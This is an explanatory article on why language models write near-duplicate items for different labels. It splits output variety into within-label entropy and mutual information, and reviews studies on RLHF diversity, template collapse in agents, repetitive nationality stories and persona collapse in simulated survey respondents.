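# Why language models write near-duplicate items when asked for different targets

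## Asking a language model for many different items

Large language models are computer programs that learn, from very large collections of text, to continue whatever text they are given. Most people know them as chatbots that answer one question at a time, but people also use them to write in bulk, such as an exam question for every topic on a syllabus, a story for every country, or a test case for every value an AI system ought to respect. In bulk writing, many of the results are typically about the same few things, even though every request names a different subject.

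### The procedure and its users

The procedure uses a template and a list of *labels*, which might be countries, personality traits, exam topics or values. The template is a prompt with a gap in it, such as "Write a short scenario that tests whether a person shows ___." For each label, a script fills the gap, sends the prompt to the model and stores the reply, called an *item*. Each call is separate, so the model has no access to earlier items unless the script includes them in the prompt.

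Makers of training data ask language models for many different items because they need more text than people can write for them. *VOYAGER* (Amballa, Saidutta and colleagues, 2025) describes a growing use of language models to produce datasets for training and evaluating other models, and notes that earlier work found such data short on variety. Labels are often meant to add that variety. For *SemEval-2026 Task 4* (2026), a research competition on judging how alike two stories are, the organisers found their first machine-written stories repetitive, so they began inserting seed topics such as "love triangle" into a placeholder in the prompt. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) crosses two lists, 500 behaviours per topic and 100 types of document, to avoid the repetition that a single prompt would produce. Labels may achieve little by themselves, since *Generating Diverse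 and Verified Synthetic Clinical Notes with Labels by Construction* (2026) ranks label-guided generation as the weakest way of controlling variety.

As exam boards move from expert authors to automatic generation, their question banks fill with items that may overlap. *A Dual-Dimensional LLM Framework for Automated Item Incidental Content Similarity Analysis* (2026) calls automated similarity checks necessary for managing them. In *New Exam Security Questions in the AI Era*, Wang (2025) had three models write a total of 160 medical board questions for four clinical activities. Models working only from public descriptions could still produce questions close to those written with the board's confidential guidance, which is a security problem.

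In survey research, the label is a description of a person, such as their age, country and education, and the researcher asks the model to answer as that person would. *Assessing the Reliability of Persona-Conditioned LLMs as Synthetic Survey Respondents* (2026) used eight demographic attributes and collected one answer from each simulated respondent to each question. Researchers are drawn to this method because it simulates a public cheaply. According to *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation* (2026), the recurring complaint in the literature is that these simulated publics vary too little and turn groups into caricatures.

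Researchers who test how AI systems behave also make heavy use of language models to generate test scenarios. In *Bloom*, Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues (2025) argue for generating scenarios automatically because hand-built tests take a lot of researchers' time and lose their value once they leak into training data. Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025), in *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, drew 150,000 random pairs from a list of over 3,000 values, asked models for user requests that set the two values in each pair against each other, and ended up with more than 410,000 scenarios. On a smaller scale, Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland and colleagues (2026), in *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)*, gave the model the name, definition and examples of one behaviour per call and requested three scenarios each time, which produced 2,427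 scenarios for 809 behaviours.

### Ten acceptable items, one repetitive set

Here is an invented example. The template is the one above, the labels are ten traits, and each row condenses one item.

| Label | Item |
|---|---|
| Honesty | Maya finds an error in a report her manager has already sent to a client. |
| Courage | An hour before the board meets, Daniel sees that his boss's report is wrong. |
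| Loyalty | Priya learns that a teammate will take the blame for a faulty report. |
| Patience | Tom explains the same mistake in a report to a new colleague for the fourth time. |
| Humility | An intern tells Elena, a senior analyst, that her report contains a mistake. |
| Fairness | Two colleagues want credit for catching the error in a report. |
| Curiosity | Sam notices a figure in a report that doesn't add up. Nobody has asked him to check it. |
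| Playfulness | Nina has to run a team meeting after a botched report has soured the mood. |
| Thrift | Aisha's sister asks for a loan in the week Aisha's car breaks down. |
| Tact | A friend asks Leo what he really thinks of her wedding speech. |

A reviewer would probably approve the row for humility, and most of the others, if they saw each one alone. The names, job titles and morals differ, but the ten items cover only three different situations instead of ten. Eight of the items are about a mistake in a report, which is the *default topic* of this template.

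Quality checks often miss near-duplicates because they rate each item separately. In ImpactBench, ten internal experts judged whether scenarios were realistic and useful tests of their target behaviours, and gave them a mean of 2.97 on a four-point scale. For *Pressure Reveals Character* (2026), another set of behavioural tests, 100 raters scored scenarios for plausibility, clarity, relevance, fit and naturalness. A set of a hundred near-copies of one good scenario could score well on all five. Ratings like these could not reveal whether either set is repetitive. *Generative AI mode collapse*, an online overview of the wider problem, similarly explains that the loss of variety persists because it shows up across a whole body of output and not in casual use.

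Some projects do compare items across the whole set. *Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior -- and Would Our Instruments Tell Us?* (2026) describes a filter that rejects any scenario that duplicates an earlier one in structure or content, and Bloom includes a model that rates how varied the full suite is.

### How a model picks its words

A language model writes in *tokens*, each a word or a piece of one. Given the text so far, it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. The software draws one token at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text, and repeats the process. The probability of a whole passage is therefore the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each conditional on everything before it. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (Xie and Hu, 2026) gives this formula for this family of models.

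*Temperature* is a setting that controls how often less likely tokens are drawn. The software raises each probability to the power 1/T, where T is the temperature, and rescales the results so they add up to 1. Suppose the text so far is "Maya finds an error in a", and the model gives "report" a probability of 0.90, "budget" 0.09 and "recipe" 0.01. At T = 1 these probabilities don't change. At T = 0.5 "report" rises to 0.99. At T = 2 it falls to 0.70, while "budget" rises to 0.22 and "recipe" to 0.07. *Improving Diversity in Language Models* (2025) explains that a temperature of zero makes the choice deterministic, and a very high one pushes it towards an equal chance for every token.

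*Entropy*, measured in bits, is a standard measure of how spread out such a set of probabilities is. The formula, H = −Σ p log₂ p, multiplies each probability by its base-2 logarithm, adds up the results and reverses the sign. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, and a fair six-sided die has about 2.58. A coin that lands heads nine times in ten has only 0.47, because its outcome is rarely a surprise, and a two-headed coin has an entropy of 0. In the example of Maya's error, raising the temperature from 1 to 2 increases the entropy of the next word from 0.52 bits to 1.12.

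Entropy can also measure how varied the topics are. Ten items on ten different topics would have an entropy of 3.32 bits. The ten items in the table, with eight on one topic and one each on two others, have an entropy of 0.92 bits, less than the 1 bit of a fair coin toss.

Raising the temperature increases the entropy of the next token, but it can do so without much change in the variety of topics, which is what someone asking for many different items cares about. *Dynamic Context Evolution for Scalable Synthetic Data Generation* (2026) says that temperature controls the randomness of word selection but does not influence which concepts the model expresses. That is a little too absolute, since a different early word can change where a story goes, but experiments support the general point. In *Multi-LLM Systems Exhibit Robust Semantic Collapse* (2026), meaning generally moved most within a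 run at middling temperatures and less at the highest setting, perhaps because incoherent text can't develop in a consistent direction. *Do Large Language Models Capture the Diversity in their Training Data?* (2026) found that OLMo needed a temperature of about 1.9 to match its training data on a measure of entropy, and that its text then scored worse than the real text on both quality measures.

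Short answers behave differently. *Beyond Marginal Distributions* (2026) reports that at low temperatures the simulated answers to several survey questions were concentrated on very few options, and that higher temperatures substantially reduced this concentration but produced more invalid answers. Length is a plausible reason for the difference, since changing one token can change the whole answer when it is a single choice from a list, while a story can vary in hundreds of tokens and keep its plot.

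Some products also no longer let users change the temperature. The OpenAI developer forum thread *GPT-5 models* records an error message saying that the model accepts only the default temperature of 1, and OpenRouter's *Claude 5 Sonnet Migration Guide* says that Claude 5 Sonnet ignores the setting.

### Base models and post-trained models

The probabilities come from training, which has two broad phases. The first produces a *base model*, which only continues text. If a user types in a question, the model may answer it or write more questions, as if continuing a list on a web page. The second phase, *post-training*, turns the base model into an assistant, usually through some mixture of the following methods.

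- Supervised fine-tuning trains the model to imitate example answers to example requests.
- Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) collects people's choices between pairs of answers, trains a second model to predict those choices, and adjusts the first model to produce answers that the second one scores highly.
- Direct preference optimisation (DPO) uses the same kind of paired choices but skips the second model, directly raising the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one.
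- Reinforcement learning more generally has the model attempt tasks and reinforces whatever earns a reward, for instance code that passes its tests.

Base and post-trained models are less distinct in use than in training. *Is Convergence Inevitable?* (2026) sampled metaphors for time, nostalgia, doubt, language and hope from base models, and the results were most uniform when the prompt cast the base model as an assistant. Post-training may also make temperature less effective at varying the outputs. *Generative AI mode collapse* claims that post-trained models give the same outputs at all temperatures, but the survey results in *Beyond Marginal Distributions* show that this can't be true of every model and task.

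### Comparing texts by embeddings

Nobody can compare 400,000 scenarios from memory, so researchers use an *embedding* model, a program that turns each text into a long list of numbers, or vector. Texts on related matters get vectors that point in similar directions. *Cosine similarity* measures the angle between two vectors. It is calculated by multiplying their corresponding numbers, adding up the products, and dividing the sum by the product of the vectors' lengths. The result is 1 when the vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. Subtracting it from 1 gives cosine distance. To describe a whole set, researchers commonly average the distance over every pair. *Narrowing the Horizon* (Peter, Simperl and Devlin, 2026) did this with key terms from models' answers about climate solutions.

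Embedding similarity scores need careful interpretation, because even replies that express different ideas can score well above zero. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (2026) compared such replies to the same prompt, such as time as a river and time as a thief, and found an average similarity of 0.70 to 0.72. A high score can also hide real differences. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens*, Qiu, Hu and colleagues (2026) show a pair of replies that scored 0.852 but that human annotators rated 2 out of 5 for overall similarity. Embeddings are good at detecting a shared subject but much less reliable at detecting whether two texts use it in the same way, which is often the difference between a near-duplicate and a legitimate second item. Peter and colleagues therefore also sorted their key terms into 48 topics, so they could see what the answers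 were about as well as how similar they were.

### Three kinds of sameness

*Mode collapse* originally described image generators that learned to produce a few kinds of picture convincingly and neglected the rest. In a language model, it means that outputs narrow to a few likely ones. Dhingra (2026) points out in *Magic, Madness, Heaven, Sin* that this narrowing is a failure in brainstorming but desirable for a factual question, which should get the same answer every time.

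*Model collapse* has an almost identical name but is a different process. Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024), in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, define it as a degeneration over generations of models, in which each model's output contaminates the next one's training data. Rare material disappears first. If an event has a probability below one in a thousand and a model generates a thousand samples, the event is expected to appear less than once, so it may be missing from the next model's training data. When Shumailov and colleagues kept a random tenth of the original data in every round, a language model's performance declined only slightly. Researchers disagree about what counts as model collapse. *Position* (2025), a paper on the competing definitions, describes two groups looking at the same figure, one seeing collapse and the other seeing evidence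 that a model can avoid it.

Resemblance between models from different developers is distinct from repetition within one model, and the two can move in opposite directions. Qiu and colleagues compared models released from 2024 to 2026 on 25 measures of content and style. Among the measures that changed significantly, a model's replies to the same prompt became more similar to each other on 17 of 22, while replies from different models became less similar on 14 of 21.

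The repetitive set of ten scenarios is a case of mode collapse, since one model produced it in one run and nobody retrained anything. It is an unusual case because every prompt carried a different label, which should have made the items differ more. Researchers usually demonstrate mode collapse by sending a model the same prompt many times and counting the distinct answers. This *collapse across labels* can lead to model collapse only if someone later trains a model on the items. Resemblance between models matters in practice when someone splits the list among several models to get more variety, since splitting helps only as far as the models' biases differ. Zhang and colleagues used two Claude models and OpenAI's o3 in this way because they had noticed that each had its own "topical biases".

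## Variety within one label and differences between labels

Generated items can differ because the software draws words at random, even when the label stays the same, or because the label has changed. Anyone who supplies a list of labels wants the second kind of variety, but counting the topics in the finished set doesn't distinguish it from the first.

*Collapse across labels* occurs when labels that require different topics have nearly the same share of items about each topic, and a few topics account for most of the items. If every item for "thrift" is about a household budget, those items are repetitive, but collapse across labels occurs only if household budgets also dominate the items for "courage" and "patience". If every label produces the same even spread over a hundred topics, the labels have no effect, which is a serious fault, but it isn't collapse across labels because the items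 don't concentrate on a few topics.

### Splitting the variety into two parts

Let X be the topic of an item and T its label. H(X) is the entropy of the topics in the whole set, regardless of label. H(X|T), the entropy of X given T, measures within-label variety. It is the entropy of the topics under each label separately, averaged over the labels. The difference between these two quantities is the *mutual information*, I(X;T), which measures between-label separation. So the total splits into two parts:

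H(X) = H(X|T) + I(X;T)

Mutual information is the number of bits by which knowing the label reduces uncertainty about the topic. Knowing the topic reduces uncertainty about the label by the same amount. Mutual information can be calculated as I(X;T) = Σ p(t) Σ p(x|t) log₂ [p(x|t) / p(x)], where p(x) is the share of topic x in the whole set, p(x|t) is its share among the items for label t, and p(t) is the share of items that have that label. If a topic is as common under one label as it is overall, the logarithm is 0 and the topic adds nothing to that label's sum.

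Suppose a model writes 100 items for each of four labels and always uses the topic that suits the label: household budgets for thrift, rescues for courage, slow queues for patience and lost wallets for honesty. Each topic then has 100 items, so the entropy of the topic, H(X), is 2 bits. The label determines the topic, so H(X|T) is 0 and the mutual information between topic and label is 2 bits.

Now suppose every label gets 25 items on each topic. Each topic still has 100 items, as in the set that followed its labels perfectly, so H(X) is still 2 bits. But a quarter of the items for courage are now about slow queues. Knowing the label doesn't help predict the topic, so H(X|T) is also 2 bits and the mutual information is 0.

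A default topic gives an intermediate result. Suppose 70 of the 100 items for each label are about the default topic, a mistake in a report, and the other 30 are about the label's own topic. Across the whole set, the default topic has a share of 0.70 and each of the others has 0.075, so H(X) is about 1.48 bits. Each label has only two topics, with shares of 0.70 and 0.30, so the entropy within a label is 0.88 bits. The mutual information is the difference, 0.60 bits.

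Even this remaining connection between label and topic can disappear without changing the topic counts. The model might write about report mistakes 70% of the time and spread the rest evenly over the other four topics, whatever the label. Within-label variety would then rise from 0.88 to 1.48 bits while the mutual information fell to 0. Anyone who measured only within-label variety would see an improvement.

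| What each label gets | Total, in bits | Within-label variety | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Its own topic every time | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| All four topics equally often | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Default topic 70%, own topic 30% | 1.48 | 0.88 | 0.60 |
| Default topic 70%, each of the other four 7.5% | 1.48 | 1.48 | 0 |

Estimating these quantities takes several items per label. With one item per label, as in the earlier table of ten traits, the estimate of within-label variety is always 0, and all the variety in the set appears to come from the labels. Two items per label are still too few. If the labels had no effect and the model picked one of four topics at random for each item, the two items for a label would share a topic a quarter of the time, giving an entropy of 0, and differ the rest of the time, giving an entropy of 1 bit. The estimate of within-label variety would average 0.75 bits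 instead of 2, and with many labels the estimated mutual information would be about 1.25 bits instead of 0.

Ecologists use the same identity to compare the species in different places. In *Generalization of the Partitioning of Shannon Diversity*, Marcon, Scotti and colleagues (2014) divide total diversity into the diversity within communities and the information gained by knowing which community is which, and propose a correction for estimation bias. Ecologists also convert mutual information into an effective number of distinct groups, as *Exploring the under-investigated “microbial dark matter” of drinking water treatment plants* does for groups of microbe samples. If the mutual information is in bits, the conversion is to raise 2 to that power. The set that followed its labels perfectly gives 4, the number of labels. The set with 70% of items on the default topic and 30% on each label's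 own topic gives about 1.5. *Conditional Vendi Score* (2024) makes a similar split using embeddings, without sorting items into topics.

### Earlier studies of chatbots and summaries

Researchers noticed default answers in chatbots before today's language models. In *A Diversity-Promoting Objective Function for Neural Conversation Models* (2015), Li, Galley and colleagues trained a model on film subtitles. Its most probable reply to "What are you doing?", "What is your name?" and "How old are you?" was "I don't know" each time. To fix this, they scored each candidate reply by the logarithm of its probability given the message, minus a multiple of the logarithm of its probability regardless of the message. When that multiple is 1, the score is the pointwise mutual information between the message and the reply. On the subtitle data, one version raised the ratio of distinct two-word sequences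 to total words from 1.4% to 6.6%.

Rewarding variety alone wouldn't have made the replies informative. In *Generating Informative and Diverse Conversational Responses via Adversarial Information Maximization* (2018), Zhang, Galley and colleagues pointed out that a chatbot might alternate between "I don't know", "I haven't a clue" and "I haven't the foggiest", which are different but equally uninformative. They therefore trained a second model to predict the message from the reply, and rewarded the chatbot for replies that made this easier.

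Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*, applied a similar distinction to post-training. They trained the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model to summarise Reddit posts, first by supervised fine-tuning and then by RLHF, and had each version write 16 summaries of each of 500 posts. *Per-input diversity* is how much the 16 summaries of one post differ, averaged over the posts. *Across-input diversity* is how much summaries of different posts differ, using one summary per post.

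Kirk and colleagues measured diversity by the number of distinct word sequences, by embedding distance and by contradictions between sentences. On the first two measures, RLHF greatly reduced diversity among outputs for the same input but only slightly reduced diversity across inputs. The third measure showed no meaningful difference. They considered the small reduction across inputs the first rigorous demonstration that RLHF makes a model's outputs more alike even when the inputs differ. To check whether the reward model was solely responsible, they also used it to pick the best of 16 summaries from the supervised model. This did not reduce diversity across inputs on the first two measures.

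However, across-input diversity corresponds to H(X), not to mutual information, so a drop in it could come from either part of the total. A rough equivalent of mutual information is across-input diversity minus per-input diversity, which shows how much further apart two summaries are when they are about different posts. The table gives this difference for the embedding distances that Kirk and colleagues found in the smallest and largest models of a second family, OPT. In their conference slides, Kirk and colleagues describe this as a measure of "topic or content" diversity.

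| Model and training | Per-input | Across-input | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 125 million parameters, supervised | 0.50 | 0.73 | 0.23 |
| 125 million parameters, RLHF | 0.15 | 0.63 | 0.48 |
| 6.7 billion parameters, supervised | 0.45 | 0.73 | 0.28 |
| 6.7 billion parameters, RLHF | 0.06 | 0.73 | 0.67 |

The difference is larger after RLHF at all five model sizes in the family, so by this measure RLHF made the summaries depend more on their posts. The study is strong evidence that variety is lost within one input, but weak evidence that outputs for different inputs become alike. Summaries are also easy to keep distinct because each post supplies its own topic, while a label such as "courage" leaves most of the story open. Kirk and colleagues saw no meaningful differences in diversity for general instructions, perhaps because their measures suit short texts.

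Later studies also suggest that the two kinds of variety can change separately. *ORPO* (2024) reports that the preference-training method of that name made replies to the same prompt more alike than DPO did. In one of the two models tested, replies to different prompts became less alike. But when the input is a short description of a person, which is closer to a label, training may also make replies to different inputs more alike. Dhingra reports that Murthy and colleagues (2025) found that training on human or AI feedback made simulated people less varied in their associations and perspectives than instruction tuning did.

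There is broader evidence for lower variety once the input is fixed. *Do Large Language Models Capture the Diversity in their Training Data?* reports that outputs from three model families had lower entropy given the input than the training data did, at every model size and with every sampling method tested. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) reports that, on average across 15 tasks, base models had the most diverse outputs and fully post-trained models had the least diverse.

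### Template collapse in AI agents

In *RAGEN-2* (April 2026), Wang, Gui and colleagues used mutual information to study agents, which are models that take actions to complete a task. They used reinforcement learning to train small models, mainly the 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5, on puzzles, mathematics, web search, online shopping and programming. In the puzzle Sokoban, for example, the agent pushes boxes around a grid and can't pull them. The agent writes out its reasoning before it acts, and this reasoning should depend on where the boxes are.

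During training, the reasoning often drifted towards stock passages that would suit any position. Separate attempts at the same puzzle still produced different reasoning, so its entropy remained high. Wang and colleagues call this *template collapse*, where "template" means the stock reasoning and not the fixed part of a prompt. It is one of four possibilities:

| | Reasoning depends on the input | Reasoning doesn't depend on the input |
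|---|---|---|
| Varies between attempts | Diverse reasoning | Template collapse |
| Hardly varies between attempts | Compressed reasoning | Low-entropy collapse |

The same categories apply to the four-label example. Giving each label its own topic every time is like compressed reasoning, while giving every label all four topics equally often is like template collapse. A model that always wrote about report mistakes would be in low-entropy collapse.

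Nobody can calculate the mutual information exactly for long texts, so Wang and colleagues estimate it by cross-scoring. They take a batch of P inputs with several pieces of reasoning for each. For every piece, they calculate the model's probability for that text after each of the P inputs, and check whether the probability is highest after the true input, the one the text was generated from. If the reasoning doesn't depend on the input, this happens at the chance rate of 1/P, or 1.56% for 64 inputs. A continuous version takes the logarithm of the text's probability after the true input and subtracts the logarithm of its average probability over all P inputs. Neither version requires a second model.

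When models were trained without a remedy, this estimate fell before the success rate did, while entropy stayed high. Across runs with different training settings, the best version of the estimate had a rank correlation of +0.39 with task success. The correlations for entropy were between -0.11 and -0.14, so higher entropy was associated with slightly worse performance.

A correlation of +0.39 is useful for monitoring but far from decisive, and some individual results show the opposite pattern. One way of selecting training data raised success on Sokoban from 17% to 45% while cross-scoring accuracy fell from 0.54 to 0.36. Selecting by length raised the accuracy to 0.91 but left success at 16%, so reasoning that depends on the puzzle can still be bad.

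Wang and colleagues explain template collapse as a problem of signal and noise. Reinforcement learning compares several attempts at the same input and makes the more successful ones more likely. If all the attempts earn nearly the same reward, the comparison provides little signal. Wang and colleagues prove that the part of the update that depends on reward has an upper limit proportional to the standard deviation of the rewards. Other parts don't depend on reward, notably a penalty for moving away from the original model and a bonus for entropy. These stayed about the same size for every input, so they dominated the updates when rewards barely varied.

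To test this, they sorted Sokoban puzzles by how much the rewards varied and trained four separate models, each on a different quarter. The model trained on the quarter with the most variation had a success rate of 21.1% and an estimated mutual information of 0.95, compared with 11.0% and 0.73 for the model trained on the quarter with the least. This is good evidence that uninformative rewards contribute to the problem. The role of the other parts of the update is less certain. Another of the paper's theorems implies that a model held close enough to its original version must keep roughly its original mutual information, so the penalty could protect the connection to the input as well as weaken it. In one comparison, the estimate stayed stable in runs with the penalty or the entropy bonus.

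Their remedy, *SNR-Aware Filtering*, leaves out the inputs with the least informative rewards. At each training step, it ranks the inputs by how much the rewards for their attempts vary, keeps the top ones that together account for a set share of the total variance, such as 90%, and updates the model on those alone. With the standard set-up, success rose from 12.9% to 28.9% on Sokoban and from 67.0% to 77.9% on a navigation task, but changed by less than one point on two mathematical tasks. The average across tasks improved in all 11 configurations in the main comparison. Filtering was less useful when all inputs had similar reward variance, and in one such case it reduced success by 5 points.

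Two other theorems in *RAGEN-2* apply directly to labels and topics. The first is that if a share α of a model's outputs comes from a source that does not depend on the input, the mutual information is at most (1 − α) times what it would otherwise be. With a default topic at 70%, the limit is 0.3 × 2 = 0.60 bits, the same value as in the four-label example. The mutual information is lower still if the default topic is also one label's proper topic. If the default were lost wallets, the topic for honesty, then all the items for honesty and 70% of the items for each other label would be about lost wallets, and the mutual information would be only about 0.46 bits. The second theorem is that mutual information falls whenever variety within labels increases by more than total variety does.

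The experiments apply to generated items only by analogy, because they were run on the reasoning of small agents during training. Someone working through a list of labels usually has a finished model and can't filter its training data. Cross-scoring would be the easiest method to transfer, provided the model's probabilities are available, but it scores the full text, not just the topic. A scenario about a mistake in a report could be easy to match to the label "courage" because it mentions courage once. Sorting items into topics first avoids this, because a topic derived from a text can't carry more information about the label than the text does.

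### Labels that overlap or leave the topic open

The definition of collapse across labels applies to labels that require different topics, but some labels don't. Psychologists call giving different names to the same thing the *jangle fallacy*, and *Escaping the Jingle-Jangle Jungle* uses "grit" and "conscientiousness" as an example. If "frugality" replaced "honesty" in the list of four labels, the items for both "thrift" and "frugality" could reasonably be about household budgets every time. The mutual information would then be 1.5 bits instead of 2, even though nothing was wrong with the items.

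It is hard to tell whether two labels really mean the same thing or the model has merged them. The model's own items can't settle this, but people's answers can help. *Automatic Item Generation for Personality Situational Judgment Tests with Large Language Models* (2024) compared a model-written test with an established questionnaire that covers the same traits. The average correlation between different traits was 0.38 in the model-written test and 0.50 in the questionnaire, so the model didn't generally blur the traits together. The compliance items still needed attention, because their scores correlated more strongly with the questionnaire's scores for gregariousness and openness to ideas than with its scores for compliance.

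Models can also merge labels when they answer questions. *Plausible but Not Valid* (2026) had 37 models fill in workplace questionnaires as simulated employees. For each pair of scales, it compared how strongly answers correlate between the scales with how strongly they correlate within each one, and treated the scales as distinct if the result was no higher than 0.85. On average, 67% of the pairs exceeded that limit. Based on the response logs, one reason may be that a model given a "hardworking" persona tended to answer positively on every scale, with similar wording. If real employees' answers distinguish two scales and a model's answers don't, the scales still have different meanings.

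Rewording a prompt gives a baseline for judging the effect of changing its label, since a paraphrase shouldn't change what an item is about. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) tested 42 models on 30 prompts with four paraphrases each. The average similarity was 0.821 between responses to the same prompt and 0.781 between responses to different paraphrases. Anyone with a list of labels could run the same test on their own template. If changing "courage" to "patience" makes no more difference than changing "write a scenario" to "describe a situation", the labels have almost no effect.

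Some distinct labels can rightly share an item. For example, owning up to an expensive mistake takes both honesty and courage. If each of these two labels had half its items on that topic and half on a topic of its own, the mutual information would be 0.5 bits, half of what two completely separate labels would give. The shared topic suits both labels, whereas a default topic also turns up under labels it fits badly, such as playfulness. Two near-identical scenarios about owning up to a mistake might be good tests of honesty and courage, but they can still be a problem in a question bank if the examiner needs two different questions.

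A label can also be too vague to determine a topic. Suppose "virtue" replaces "honesty" in the original list and gets all four topics equally often, while "thrift", "courage" and "patience" always get their own. The total is then 1.82 bits, of which 0.50 bits are within-label variety and 1.32 bits are mutual information. The shortfall from 2 bits is entirely due to "virtue". The inner sum of the formula, worked out for each label separately, is 1.68 bits for each of the specific labels and 0.26 bits for "virtue".

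Maximising mutual information would be a mistake for a vague label such as virtue. If the model wrote about lost wallets every time it was asked for virtue, the mutual information would be at its maximum of 2 bits, but the items would cover only one of the many things that virtue could mean. Items for a vague label are more useful as a comparison, because they show which topics the model writes about when the label hardly restricts it. If the same topics dominate the items for thrift, courage and patience, the labels have collapsed.

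## Fluent text and text that follows its label

An item can reflect its label in its wording, its message or its plot, sometimes in only one of these. For the label "patience", a reviewer could check whether the item reads well, whether it mentions patience, whether patience is its theme, and whether its *substance* depends on the label. Substance means the plot of a story, the problem in an exam question, or what a test scenario measures. The table shows an invented item for each check.

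| What the item does | Item for "patience" |
|---|---|
| Reads well | Maya finds an error in a report her manager has already sent to a client. |
| Mentions the label | Maya finds an error in a report her manager has already sent. Raising it will take patience. |
| Takes its theme from the label | Maya finds an error in a report her manager has already sent. He doesn't follow, so she calmly explains it four times. |
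| Has a substance that depends on the label | Omar is teaching his grandfather to use a phone. After an hour they are still on the first step. |

The item in which Maya explains the error four times is about patience, and a reviewer would be right to approve it. But the faulty report has nothing to do with patience, so changing the last sentence would make the item about courage or tact. The item about Omar and his grandfather never uses the word "patience", but it would be hard to turn into an item about thrift without starting again.

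A reader can judge an item's fluency, mention of the label and theme from that item alone. *Target tracking* is the degree to which an item's substance depends on its label. Checking it requires items for several labels, because it concerns what the model would have written for a different label. If the model wrote about grandfathers and phones for all ten traits, that topic would be as much a default as the faulty report.

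### One plot for 236 countries

Stories written for different nationalities are a good example of items that mention their labels without following them very far. In *AI-generated stories favour stability over change*, Rettberg and Wigers (2025) prompted gpt-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, with "Write a 1500 word potential ___ story", filling the gap with a nationality such as Norwegian or Angolan. They collected 50 stories for each of 236 countries and territories, 11,800 in all, and generated another 50 with no nationality in the prompt to see what the model writes by default.

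Most of the American stories have the same plot. A woman returns to her small home town after stressful years in the city. She learns that people are leaving, that they have lost touch with their history, or that a developer wants to demolish the old buildings. She organises a community event, the town revives, and she stays. In one story for Ghana, a village's young people have forgotten its traditions because of smartphones and the lure of the city, so the protagonist organises a festival and teaches everyone the traditional dances. In the Norwegian stories, a girl, often just back from the city, meets a forest spirit who warns her that the village is out of balance with nature. She usually restores the balance by organising the villagers.

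The national details vary much more than the plot. Norwegian stories have fjords and heroines called Freya or Astrid, and Palestinian stories almost always have an olive tree. The titles also differ by country. Of the 50 Norwegian stories, 20 are called "The Whispering Pines", while 23 of the 50 American titles begin with "The Last Train" and none contains the word "whisper". Some of the details are wrong. Rettberg and Wigers, who work in Bergen, point out that Freya is a very rare name in Norway today and that deep pine forests don't usually grow beside fjords. The plot isn't typically Norwegian either. In the country's best-known folktales, the hero Askeladden leaves home, wins a princess and half a kingdom, and never thinks of going back.

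For some countries, the label affects the story's problem as well as its scenery. Soldiers appear in the Palestinian stories, and in one of them they force the villagers into a refugee camp. The opponents in the Israeli stories are vaguer, such as a developer who wants to build hotels on an olive grove. The solution hardly changes between countries, and is usually a festival, a community artwork or the telling of stories about local heritage.

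The study tested only one small model with one bare prompt. The computer analysis covered features such as word frequencies, names and emotions, but the finding about plots comes from reading. Rettberg and Wigers read closely for four countries (Norway, the United States, Palestine and Israel), which account for 200 of the 11,800 stories, and sampled stories from many others. They report that the same content kept coming back after about ten stories per country. This is reasonable evidence that the plot is very common, but it doesn't establish what share of the stories follow it.

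They also ask whether the prompt caused the sameness. They had added the word "potential" because without it, in early tests, the model often summarised existing novels. When they later removed the word, most stories came back in the language of the country, so small changes of wording clearly mattered. A request for "a Norwegian story" may also invite a story about being Norwegian, which would make heritage a fair theme for every nationality. That could explain the nostalgia, but it explains less well why the remedy is so often a festival. For comparison, they cite a New York Times analysis of 424 films from Hallmark, a notoriously formulaic genre. In 40% of them, the heroine returned to the small town where she grew up.

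### Simulated people who answer alike

When the label describes a person, the substance of an item is the answer the simulated person gives. In *The Chameleon's Limit*, Xiao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) use the term *persona collapse* for a population of simulated people who have different descriptions but give similar answers. They wrote 1,144 personas, each with 26 attributes such as age, country, politics, occupation and hobbies. Eight models played every persona in three tasks: a 44-question personality test, 131 moral dilemmas, and short self-introductions.

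For the personality test, Xiao and colleagues compared the models with 2,058 real people. They treated each set of 44 answers as a point in a 44-dimensional space, where similar sets of answers lie close together, and took three measurements.

- *Coverage* is how much of the human range the simulated people reach. Each real person gets a neighbourhood that extends to one of their nearest human neighbours. Coverage is the share of these neighbourhoods that contain at least one simulated person.
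- *Uniformity* is how evenly the simulated people are spread. The measure compares the distance from random places to the nearest simulated person with the distance between simulated people. It is about 0.5 for a random scatter and approaches 1 when the points form tight clumps.
- *Complexity* estimates how many independent ways people differ from others who answer much as they do. If everyone could be placed on a single line from "agreeable" to "disagreeable", it would be close to 1.

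The table gives results for five of the eight models, with two further measures. *Fidelity* is the rank correlation between the level of a trait in the persona (low, neutral or high) and the test score. The effect size is the gap between the high and low groups' average scores, divided by the typical spread within a group.

| | Coverage | Uniformity | Complexity | Fidelity | Effect size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
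| Real people | 1.00 | 0.57 | 14.4 | – | – |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.80 | 0.71 | 7.3 | 0.81 | 4.2 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.64 | 0.70 | 5.1 | 0.94 | 13.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.47 | 0.69 | 5.3 | 0.92 | 7.8 |
| CoSER-Llama-8B | 0.16 | 0.91 | 4.6 | 0.80 | 4.1 |
| MiniMax-M2-Her | 0.06 | 0.50 | 22.3 | 0.41 | 1.1 |

No model matches the human reference on all measures. Qwen3-4B reaches most of the human neighbourhoods, but its simulated people differ in about half as many ways as real people do. CoSER-Llama-8B, a model trained for role-play, gave the middle answer to 83.7% of the questions. MiniMax-M2-Her would rank first on variety alone, because its answers are the most complex and the least clumped, but almost all of them fall outside the range of real people and they follow the personas poorly.

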